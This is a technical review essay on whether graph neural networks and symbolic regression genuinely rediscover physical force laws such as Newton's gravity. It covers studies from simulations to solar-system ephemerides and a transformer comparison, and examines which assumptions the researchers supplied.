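The second fit may have worked better because it made errors in masses such as that of Venus easier to detect. Venus pulls on the Sun about 13% as hard as Jupiter does, so a network that ignores this pull has a squared relative error of about 0.018 for the Sun. That is a third of the total loss of 0.054 reported in 2021, and it can easily be hidden by the network's other errors. The second fit used the exact law, which nearly eliminates those other errors and leaves the missing pull of Venus as one of the largest. The masses that are still poorly estimated should then belong mostly to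 bodies that barely affect the others, which would explain the stronger correlation.

### Why the formula beats its own network

Lemos and colleagues also used the network to compute whole orbits, feeding each predicted position back in as the next input. The orbits stayed close to the true ones for several months, then drifted away. Using the same learned masses, the formula was more accurate than the network. With refitted masses, it was as accurate over three years as Newton's law with the correct masses.

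A formula fitted to a network's output can be more accurate than the network. The network's errors vary with distance and direction, and a formula with one adjustable constant can't reproduce them. If the formula has the right form, fitting it to many pairs averages out much of the error. Lemos and colleagues similarly attribute the improvement to the search's preference for simple expressions.

Small errors in the force add up over an orbit. If the Sun's pull on Earth were 1% too strong, Earth's year would be about 2% too short, and after three years Earth would be about 22 degrees ahead of its true position. The formula also has the advantage that its force always points along the line between the bodies and conserves energy. The network learned this only approximately from rotated examples, so planets simulated with it could slowly gain or lose energy.

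The formula still needs an accurate value of G. The 2021 version gave 2.88 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 2.96 × 10⁻⁴, which is 2.7% too low. An error of that size would put Earth about 19 degrees behind its true position after one year, so refitting G probably improved the planets' orbits more than refitting their masses did.

### With a free node function

The main experiment fixed the message size and built in Newton's second and third laws, so it can't show whether forces would emerge in the messages without these constraints. However, in 2021 Lemos and colleagues briefly described a version that replaced the division by mass with a second neural network. It fitted the accelerations about as well, but the learned numbers no longer resembled masses, and symbolic regression no longer recovered Newton's law of gravity.

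"Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning" explains that the edge function can apply any transformation to the mass and the second network can undo it. The learned numbers could even be arbitrary labels for the 31 bodies, with the masses stored in the weights of the two networks. Dividing by the learned number rules out arbitrary labels for any body that noticeably affects others.

The messages may still have encoded the forces despite the failure. They had as many components as the force, so the messages to each body could have been a linear transformation of the forces on it, with a different matrix for each body. The search could still have failed because it had only arbitrary name tags in place of the masses, and no short formula converts the tags into masses. Fitting the messages to the known forces separately for each receiving body would test whether the messages encoded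 them, but the paper reports no such fit and leaves the question to future work.

In the bottleneck experiments of 2019 and 2020, a message size equal to the force dimension was enough for the formula search to succeed, but those networks received the true masses. When the masses are hidden, as they can be in real problems, the one published comparison suggests that the search also needs a constraint on how the network uses them.

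### Are the orbits observations?

Lemos and colleagues took their data from HORIZONS, a service run by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). According to JPL's *Horizons System* (2022), the service finds the position and velocity of a planet, a moon or the Sun by interpolating in an ephemeris, a stored table of where the body is at each time. Lemos and colleagues nevertheless describe the data as real observations and contrast them with the simulations of earlier work.

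According to JPL's *Description of Orbits and Ephemerides*, JPL produces these tables by predicting future measurements with its best physical model, comparing the predictions with actual measurements, and adjusting the model and the orbits to reduce the difference. It repeats this as new measurements arrive. The orbits are numerical solutions of equations of motion that already include gravity.

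The planetary data probably came from the DE430 ephemeris or its longer version, DE431. HORIZONS used these from 2013 to April 2021, according to JPL's *Updating to DE440/441 Planetary Ephemeris (Horizons)* (2021), and the first version of the study appeared in 2021. Data from the successor, DE440/441, would make no difference here, since Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021) describe the same procedure of fitting integrated orbits to observations in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*. JPL produces the orbits of other planets' moons with separate software.

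*The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431* (Folkner, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes the model, which treats the Sun, Moon, planets and 343 asteroids as attracting points and adds corrections for relativity, tides and the shapes of the Sun, Earth and Moon. At Earth's distance from the Sun, relativity changes accelerations by a few parts in 100 million, so a network with errors of a few per cent could not have detected it. In effect, the network trained on solutions of Newton's law with tiny additions.

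The study isn't simply circular, because the model used to compute the orbits has to agree with the measurements. Folkner and colleagues estimate that radio tracking of spacecraft determines the inner planets' orbits to within a kilometre. If planets did not follow this law, no choice of masses and starting positions would fit the measurements that well. Any other equally accurate record of the inner planets would contain nearly the same orbits.

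The half-hourly accelerations used as the training target for Neptune came from the equations, because no instrument could have measured them. In half an hour the Sun's gravity bends Neptune's path away from a straight line by about 11 metres, while Folkner and colleagues give the accuracy of Neptune's position as several thousand kilometres. The stored orbits are also smooth, without the scatter and gaps of telescope measurements, although Lemos and colleagues call their data noisy.

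The experiment shows that the method can recover a law and many unknown masses from clean orbits in a realistic system, with a huge range of scales and some small bodies missing. It doesn't show that the method can find a law in astronomical measurements. A direct test would have to estimate the orbits from measured angles, distances and radio signals without assuming the force law.

### Other hidden properties

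Later networks have recovered more complicated hidden properties. *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (Allier, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach by giving each particle two learned numbers instead of one. In its simulations of moving particles, the network has no free node function and uses the sum or average of the messages directly as the velocity or acceleration.

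One simulation had 960 particles with 16 different masses, which attracted each other by an inverse-square law within a limited range. PySR recovered the power law and the masses, and a plot of recovered against true masses had a slope of 1.01 and an R² of 1.00. The results were almost as good when the masses varied continuously. As with the solar system, the network's predicted positions drifted far from the true ones even though the recovered law was good.

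In another simulation, the particles had charges of −1, 1 or 2. The search recovered the inverse-square law with a different coefficient for each product of two charges, and Allier and colleagues inferred the charges from the products with a precision of 0.02. The products don't determine the overall sign of the charges, because reversing the sign of every charge leaves the products unchanged.

In the gravity simulation, random errors with a standard deviation of 40% of the training targets had little effect, but removing particles from the data badly degraded the results, although the method still recovered the exponent of the law. Missing bodies matter less for the solar system because the ones that Lemos and colleagues left out are so light. For some systems, the method also failed to find a formula. In a simulation of flocking with 16 or more types of particle, symbolic regression did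 not find the interaction, even though the particles could be sorted almost perfectly by type using the learned numbers.

In some systems, the hidden property is the connection between nodes. Allier and colleagues recovered the connection strengths in a simulated signalling network of nearly a thousand nodes, and *Hamiltonian Graph Inference Networks* addresses the same problem using energies.

The closest comparison using actual measurements is a laboratory study, *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, by Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023). They filmed charged dust particles floating in an ionised gas, up to 200 times per second. They then trained three neural networks together, one for the force between two particles, one for the surroundings and one for drag. Like a graph network, their model applies one learned function to every pair of particles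 and sums the results, though they do not call it a graph network.

The particles' masses were unknown, so Yu and colleagues labelled each particle with its average height, since heavier ones float lower. They did not impose Newton's third law. The forces between two particles here are not equal and opposite, because ions streaming past each particle leave a wake below it that pulls on its neighbours.

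The model fitted the measured accelerations with an R² above 0.99. The true forces were unknown, so Yu and colleagues checked the model by inferring each particle's mass in two independent ways. The two estimates agreed with each other and with the particle sizes seen under a microscope. This agreement is a stronger check than prediction error alone, because a model that divided the acceleration wrongly between its three networks would be unlikely to give consistent masses.

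Yu and colleagues interpreted the learned forces by fitting a known approximate formula to pairs of particles at the same height, instead of searching for a new formula. Simple theory predicts that a particle's charge grows as its mass to the power 1/3. They found powers from 0.30 to 0.80, rising with the gas pressure. They also found that the distance over which the plasma screens the force grows with particle size, although it is usually assumed to depend only on the plasma.

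## How much of the recovered law did the researchers supply?

In 2019 Cranmer and colleagues wrote that they had recovered Newton's law of gravitation "without prior knowledge", although the formula they printed was for a 1/r force. In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues claimed only that they had used no prior knowledge of each force's form. This narrower claim is accurate, but before the search began, the researchers had decided how forces combine, what the network should predict, and which variables and operations a formula could contain.

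| | Simulations, 2019 | Simulations, 2020 | Solar system, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | pairwise, added up | pairwise, added up | pairwise, added up, equal and opposite |
| From summed message to prediction | learned | learned | division by a learned mass |
| Training target | change in velocity | exact acceleration | acceleration from smooth orbits |
| Masses and charges | given | given | masses learned |
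| Position variables in the search | displacements and distance | displacements and distance | displacements and distance |
| Permitted operations | + − × ÷ | also powers, exponentials, logarithms, comparisons, IF | + − × ÷ |
| Message size | force dimension | force dimension, or 100 | force dimension |
| Component fitted | one | the most significant | each of the three |
| Choice of formula | selection score | selection score | selection score, then a check on orbits |
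| **Left to find** | **dependence on distance, direction and mass** | **the same, plus charge and cutoff** | **the same as in 2019, plus the masses and G** |

Tan and colleagues kept most of the 2020 arrangement in 2026, but they added pruning and changed the permitted operations.

### Ready-made distances

The edge functions in the 2020 work received the positions of both particles, so training had to produce a function that depends only on the difference between those positions. The formula search was easier because the researchers gave it the displacements and the distance r.

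We can use the complexity count from the 1/r² list to estimate how much this helped. A message that mixes m₂Δx/r³ and m₂Δy/r³ has a complexity of 16 when m₂ is factored out. Without r, the search has to write r³ as (Δx² + Δy²)^1.5, which raises the complexity to 22. If raw coordinates also replace the displacements, it rises to 34, above the limit of 25 that Tan and colleagues set.

In the solar-system study, the search could not have found Newton's law without this help. The four operations that Lemos and colleagues allowed cannot produce r³ from the displacements, because that takes a square root. The 1/r law of 2019 doesn't need one, because its message contains r², which is Δx² + Δy².

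The researchers supplied r but not its exponent, which still came from the messages. None of these studies reports running the search without r, which would show how much the extra variable matters.

The choice of permitted operations also matters. The search could express the cutoff at r = 2 exactly only because the 2020 list included comparisons and IF. Most of the other laws needed neither, and the search still recovered them. Extra operations therefore seem harmless for laws this simple, but the search can't recover the exact law if a necessary operation is missing.

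### Masses, components and the final choice

If researchers don't supply the true masses, the search has no variable for mass. Lemos and colleagues solved this by learning the masses, but the search failed when they replaced the division by mass with an unconstrained node function. In the 2020 work, the search failed on all eight standard networks, which had neither a small message size nor a penalty.

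The choice of component matters most when messages have many components. With 100 components and no way to rank them, a researcher would have to run 100 searches and decide which results to believe. In the solar-system study, the messages had only three components, and Lemos and colleagues report similar results for all three.

The researchers also say that the rule for choosing a formula needs more work, and that scientists should treat the candidates as a shortlist for further experiments. For example, a formula on their list with complexity 17 gave the same orbits as Newton's law, which had complexity 13, so only the preference for simplicity separated the two.

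In the simulations, the researchers also had the advantage of already knowing the laws. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish interpretations that verify an idea the researcher already has from those that discover a new one. Comparing messages with true forces is verification. A formula search can discover something new, but in the 2020 success table, a formula counts as a success only if it matches a law the researchers had put into the simulator.

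### Accelerations without measurement errors

Someone with only measured positions would have to estimate the accelerations that the simulator supplied exactly, for example from three successive positions a time Δt apart:

a ≈ (x₊ − 2x₀ + x₋)/Δt²

If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the estimated acceleration has an error with standard deviation √6 σ/Δt², where Δt is the time step. The spring simulations used a time step of 0.01, so with σ = 0.001, which is less than a thousandth of the typical starting distance between two particles, the error in the acceleration would be about 24. The true spring accelerations in the 2026 data have a standard deviation of 7.5.

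Using positions ten steps apart would reduce the error to about 0.24, but averaging over the longer time would blur close encounters, where the force changes fastest.

A network can learn the law despite large errors in its training targets, because independent errors average out over many examples. This is probably why Allier and colleagues could add errors of 40% to their targets with little effect. Errors in the input positions are more harmful. They change the apparent distance between two particles, so the network learns a smoothed version of the steep rise in force at short range. More data of the same kind does not remove this bias.

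Lemos and colleagues added noise to their inputs to keep predicted orbits stable over long periods, but left their targets unchanged. Neither the 2020 nor the 2026 comparison of network types includes independent measurement errors, so we don't know whether bottleneck networks would keep their advantage on noisy data.

### Forces that involve three bodies

The simulated force laws that these networks recovered all describe forces between two particles. Some real forces depend on three particles at once, so the force on particle A from B changes when C moves.

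Suppose each sender has a number g, and every pair of senders adds the product of their numbers to the receiver's acceleration. For senders with g equal to 2, 3 and 4, the total is 6 + 8 + 12 = 26. No sender has a contribution of its own that the edge function could compute, because each product involves another sender. But the edge function can send two numbers, g and g². Their sums are 9 and 29, and the node function can compute

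(9² − 29)/2 = 26.

Both functions are short formulas, so symbolic regression could recover this law, but a researcher would have to read the two formulas together. The message also needs two components to predict a single number. A bottleneck with one component could not carry enough information for three senders, so the restriction that makes messages readable when forces act in pairs would hide the law here.

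Such a failure should show up in the predictions, because a bottleneck network would predict much less accurately than a standard one. In the 2020 simulations the two had similar errors, as we would expect for pairwise forces. The same comparison could test the pairwise assumption on new data, but none of the force studies has tried it on a three-body force.

Particles carried by a fluid are a practical case in which the assumption is only approximate. Each particle disturbs the flow, which changes the drag on its neighbours. Reuter, Elmestikawy and colleagues (2025), in *Drag modelling for flows through assemblies of spherical particles with machine learning*, explain that simulations of the flow around every particle give accurate drag forces, but only for fairly small groups. A formula for the drag would make larger simulations possible.

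*Graph Networks as Inductive Bias for Genetic Programming* (Reuter, Elmestikawy and colleagues, 2023) combined a graph network with an evolutionary search for such formulas. The group had already studied one and two particles and now extended the work to any number. According to their slides, *Identifying Symbolic Models for Particle-Laden Flows with Genetic Programming* (2023), the work covered only Stokes flow, which is so slow or viscous that the fluid's inertia is negligible.

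Even in Stokes flow, particles reflect the disturbances their neighbours create, so the effects of neighbours do not add up exactly. Adding them is most accurate when the particles are far apart. A formula for one pair is therefore a useful approximation, but it cannot be the complete law, however well it fits the messages.

### Searching for the structure too

*Learning Symbolic Models for Graph-Structured Physical Mechanism* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) relaxed the assumption that the researcher must know how the parts of the formula fit together, an arrangement the paper calls the formula's skeleton. In the 2020 networks, the skeleton is fixed as an edge function, a sum and a node function.

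Shi and colleagues instead represent the skeleton as a sequence of message-passing steps and search for sequences that balance accuracy against simplicity. They then use ordinary symbolic regression to find a formula for each learned function in the chosen sequence. They tested the method on problems from mechanics, electricity and heat, and on recorded pedestrian movements, for which nobody knows a true formula.

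*Beyond Scaleup* (2024) reports that the pedestrian formulas were more precise than the social force model, a standard model in which people repel each other like particles. This is encouraging, but a more flexible formula can fit better without having the right structure. The researcher still decides which steps the search may combine.

### Several rounds of messages

Large simulators often pass messages several times before making a prediction. *A Graph Neural Network Simulation of Dispersed Systems* (2024) describes an influential design that treats a fluid and any solid objects in it as interacting particles. In such networks, each round updates every particle's description, and the next round computes messages from the updated descriptions.

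Suppose the network in the three-body example used two rounds of message passing. After the first round, B's description could include the pull of C on B, so the second message from B to A could depend on all three bodies. This gives the network another way to represent three-body forces, but the derivation that links messages to forces no longer applies because the message is no longer a function of two particles.

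The formula search would also become much harder. In later rounds, its inputs would be learned numbers with no known meaning instead of masses and distances. With ten rounds and 100 components each in the messages and the descriptions, it would have to find 2,000 formulas. Shao and colleagues needed five for their cosmology network, which had one round.

Lemos and colleagues write that they used a simple network compared with recent simulators because they wanted to extract a formula, and that they expect more powerful designs to predict better. If those designs use several rounds of message passing, their messages would probably be harder to interpret.

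### Was the law already built in?

Lemos and colleagues argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. Equations of motion require concepts of space and time, and a specific force law requires a framework such as classical mechanics. They say their result was possible only because of the laws and symmetry they had built in, and that their choice of coordinates and units made the learning easier. They present the method as a tool for scientists, not a replacement for them.

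In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that earlier systems, including those of 2020 and 2022, recovered physical laws, but say that such systems typically rely on strong assumptions that "bake in" the physics.

A short calculation shows how much Newton's second law contributes. For a nearly circular orbit of radius r and period T, the acceleration is proportional to r/T². Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is and takes 11.86 years to complete an orbit, so its acceleration is 5.2/11.86² = 0.037 times Earth's. Under an inverse-square force, the ratio would be 1/5.2², which is also 0.037. Given the second law, then, two planets are enough to suggest the exponent. The 2022 network had a harder task, because it had to find the force and 30 unknown masses together, but it started from the same laws of motion.

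The best argument that the researchers did not supply the form of the force is that the same 2020 architecture recovered different laws from different data. Nothing in the architecture favours 1/r² over 1/r, a spring or a force with a cutoff, so the form must have come from the data.

The architecture contained the assumption that forces act in pairs and add up. This was true in every simulation, so the experiments can't show whether the method would give any sign that the assumption was false. They are also weak evidence about what networks learn without constraints on their messages, because the standard networks of 2020 had the same structure and data but yielded no law. The successes show that a network can learn forces in a readable form when its messages can carry little else. That is enough for a tool that finds an unknown force law within a known framework, but it doesn't show that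 learning to predict accurately leads a network to physical laws.

### A transformer without the built-in mechanics

Tan and colleagues contrast the 2020 result with the transformer of Vafa and colleagues, which predicted orbits well but gave nonsensical force laws. They attribute the difference to the assumptions built into each network.

The transformer had 109 million weights and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received only positions, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for the next time step was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

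Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on force magnitudes, then took five samples of 1,000 predictions and searched for a formula that fit each sample using the two masses and the distance.

| Sample | Recovered formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

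Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The search could find the right law. When Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple predictor with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered m₁m₂/r² from all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all five samples came from the same trained network. If no short formula fits the network's predictions well, small differences between samples can change which poorly fitting formula symbolic regression selects. The results still show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

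The comparison with the simple predictor is also uneven. The simulated planets did not attract each other, so a planet's mass had no effect on its orbit and the transformer could not infer the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals both masses. The recovered formula, m₁/exp(r), was still wrong, so missing information about mass is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

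The contrast with graph networks still doesn't identify which assumption matters most. The transformer differed from the 2020 networks in architecture, inputs and training target. The researchers also examined it differently, by training it further to output forces instead of reading its internal messages. Vafa and colleagues call building in domain knowledge, as Lemos and colleagues did, a promising way to improve such models.

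### Changing one assumption at a time

Liu and colleagues first attributed the transformer's failure to the bins. Each bin starts with an unrelated set of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. When they fitted the true coordinates to the numbers the original transformer had learned, R² was only about 0.86. They argue that this is too inaccurate to give reliable distances, and therefore reliable forces.

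They then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that small prediction errors would not build up. The data were simpler than before, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun of constant strength. The main experiment varied how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
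| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The internal values of the network with 100 positions matched the geometry of the ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits, while those of the network with two positions matched the force. The network with 100 positions also predicted future orbits more accurately, so once again the better predictor was not the one that represented force most clearly.

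Liu and colleagues describe the limit of two positions as a minimal assumption. It is much less specific than a graph network with Newton's laws built in, but it still gives a strong hint. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The network already has both positions, so the acceleration is the main thing left to compute. In these simulations, the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position, because there is one sun and its strength never changes. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a transformer can separate the forces from several bodies or work out how those forces depend on mass.

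Liu and colleagues found the forces by fitting known quantities to the network's internal values, and point out that this requires knowing what to look for. They suggest using symbolic regression to search for laws without that knowledge, but they did not try it.
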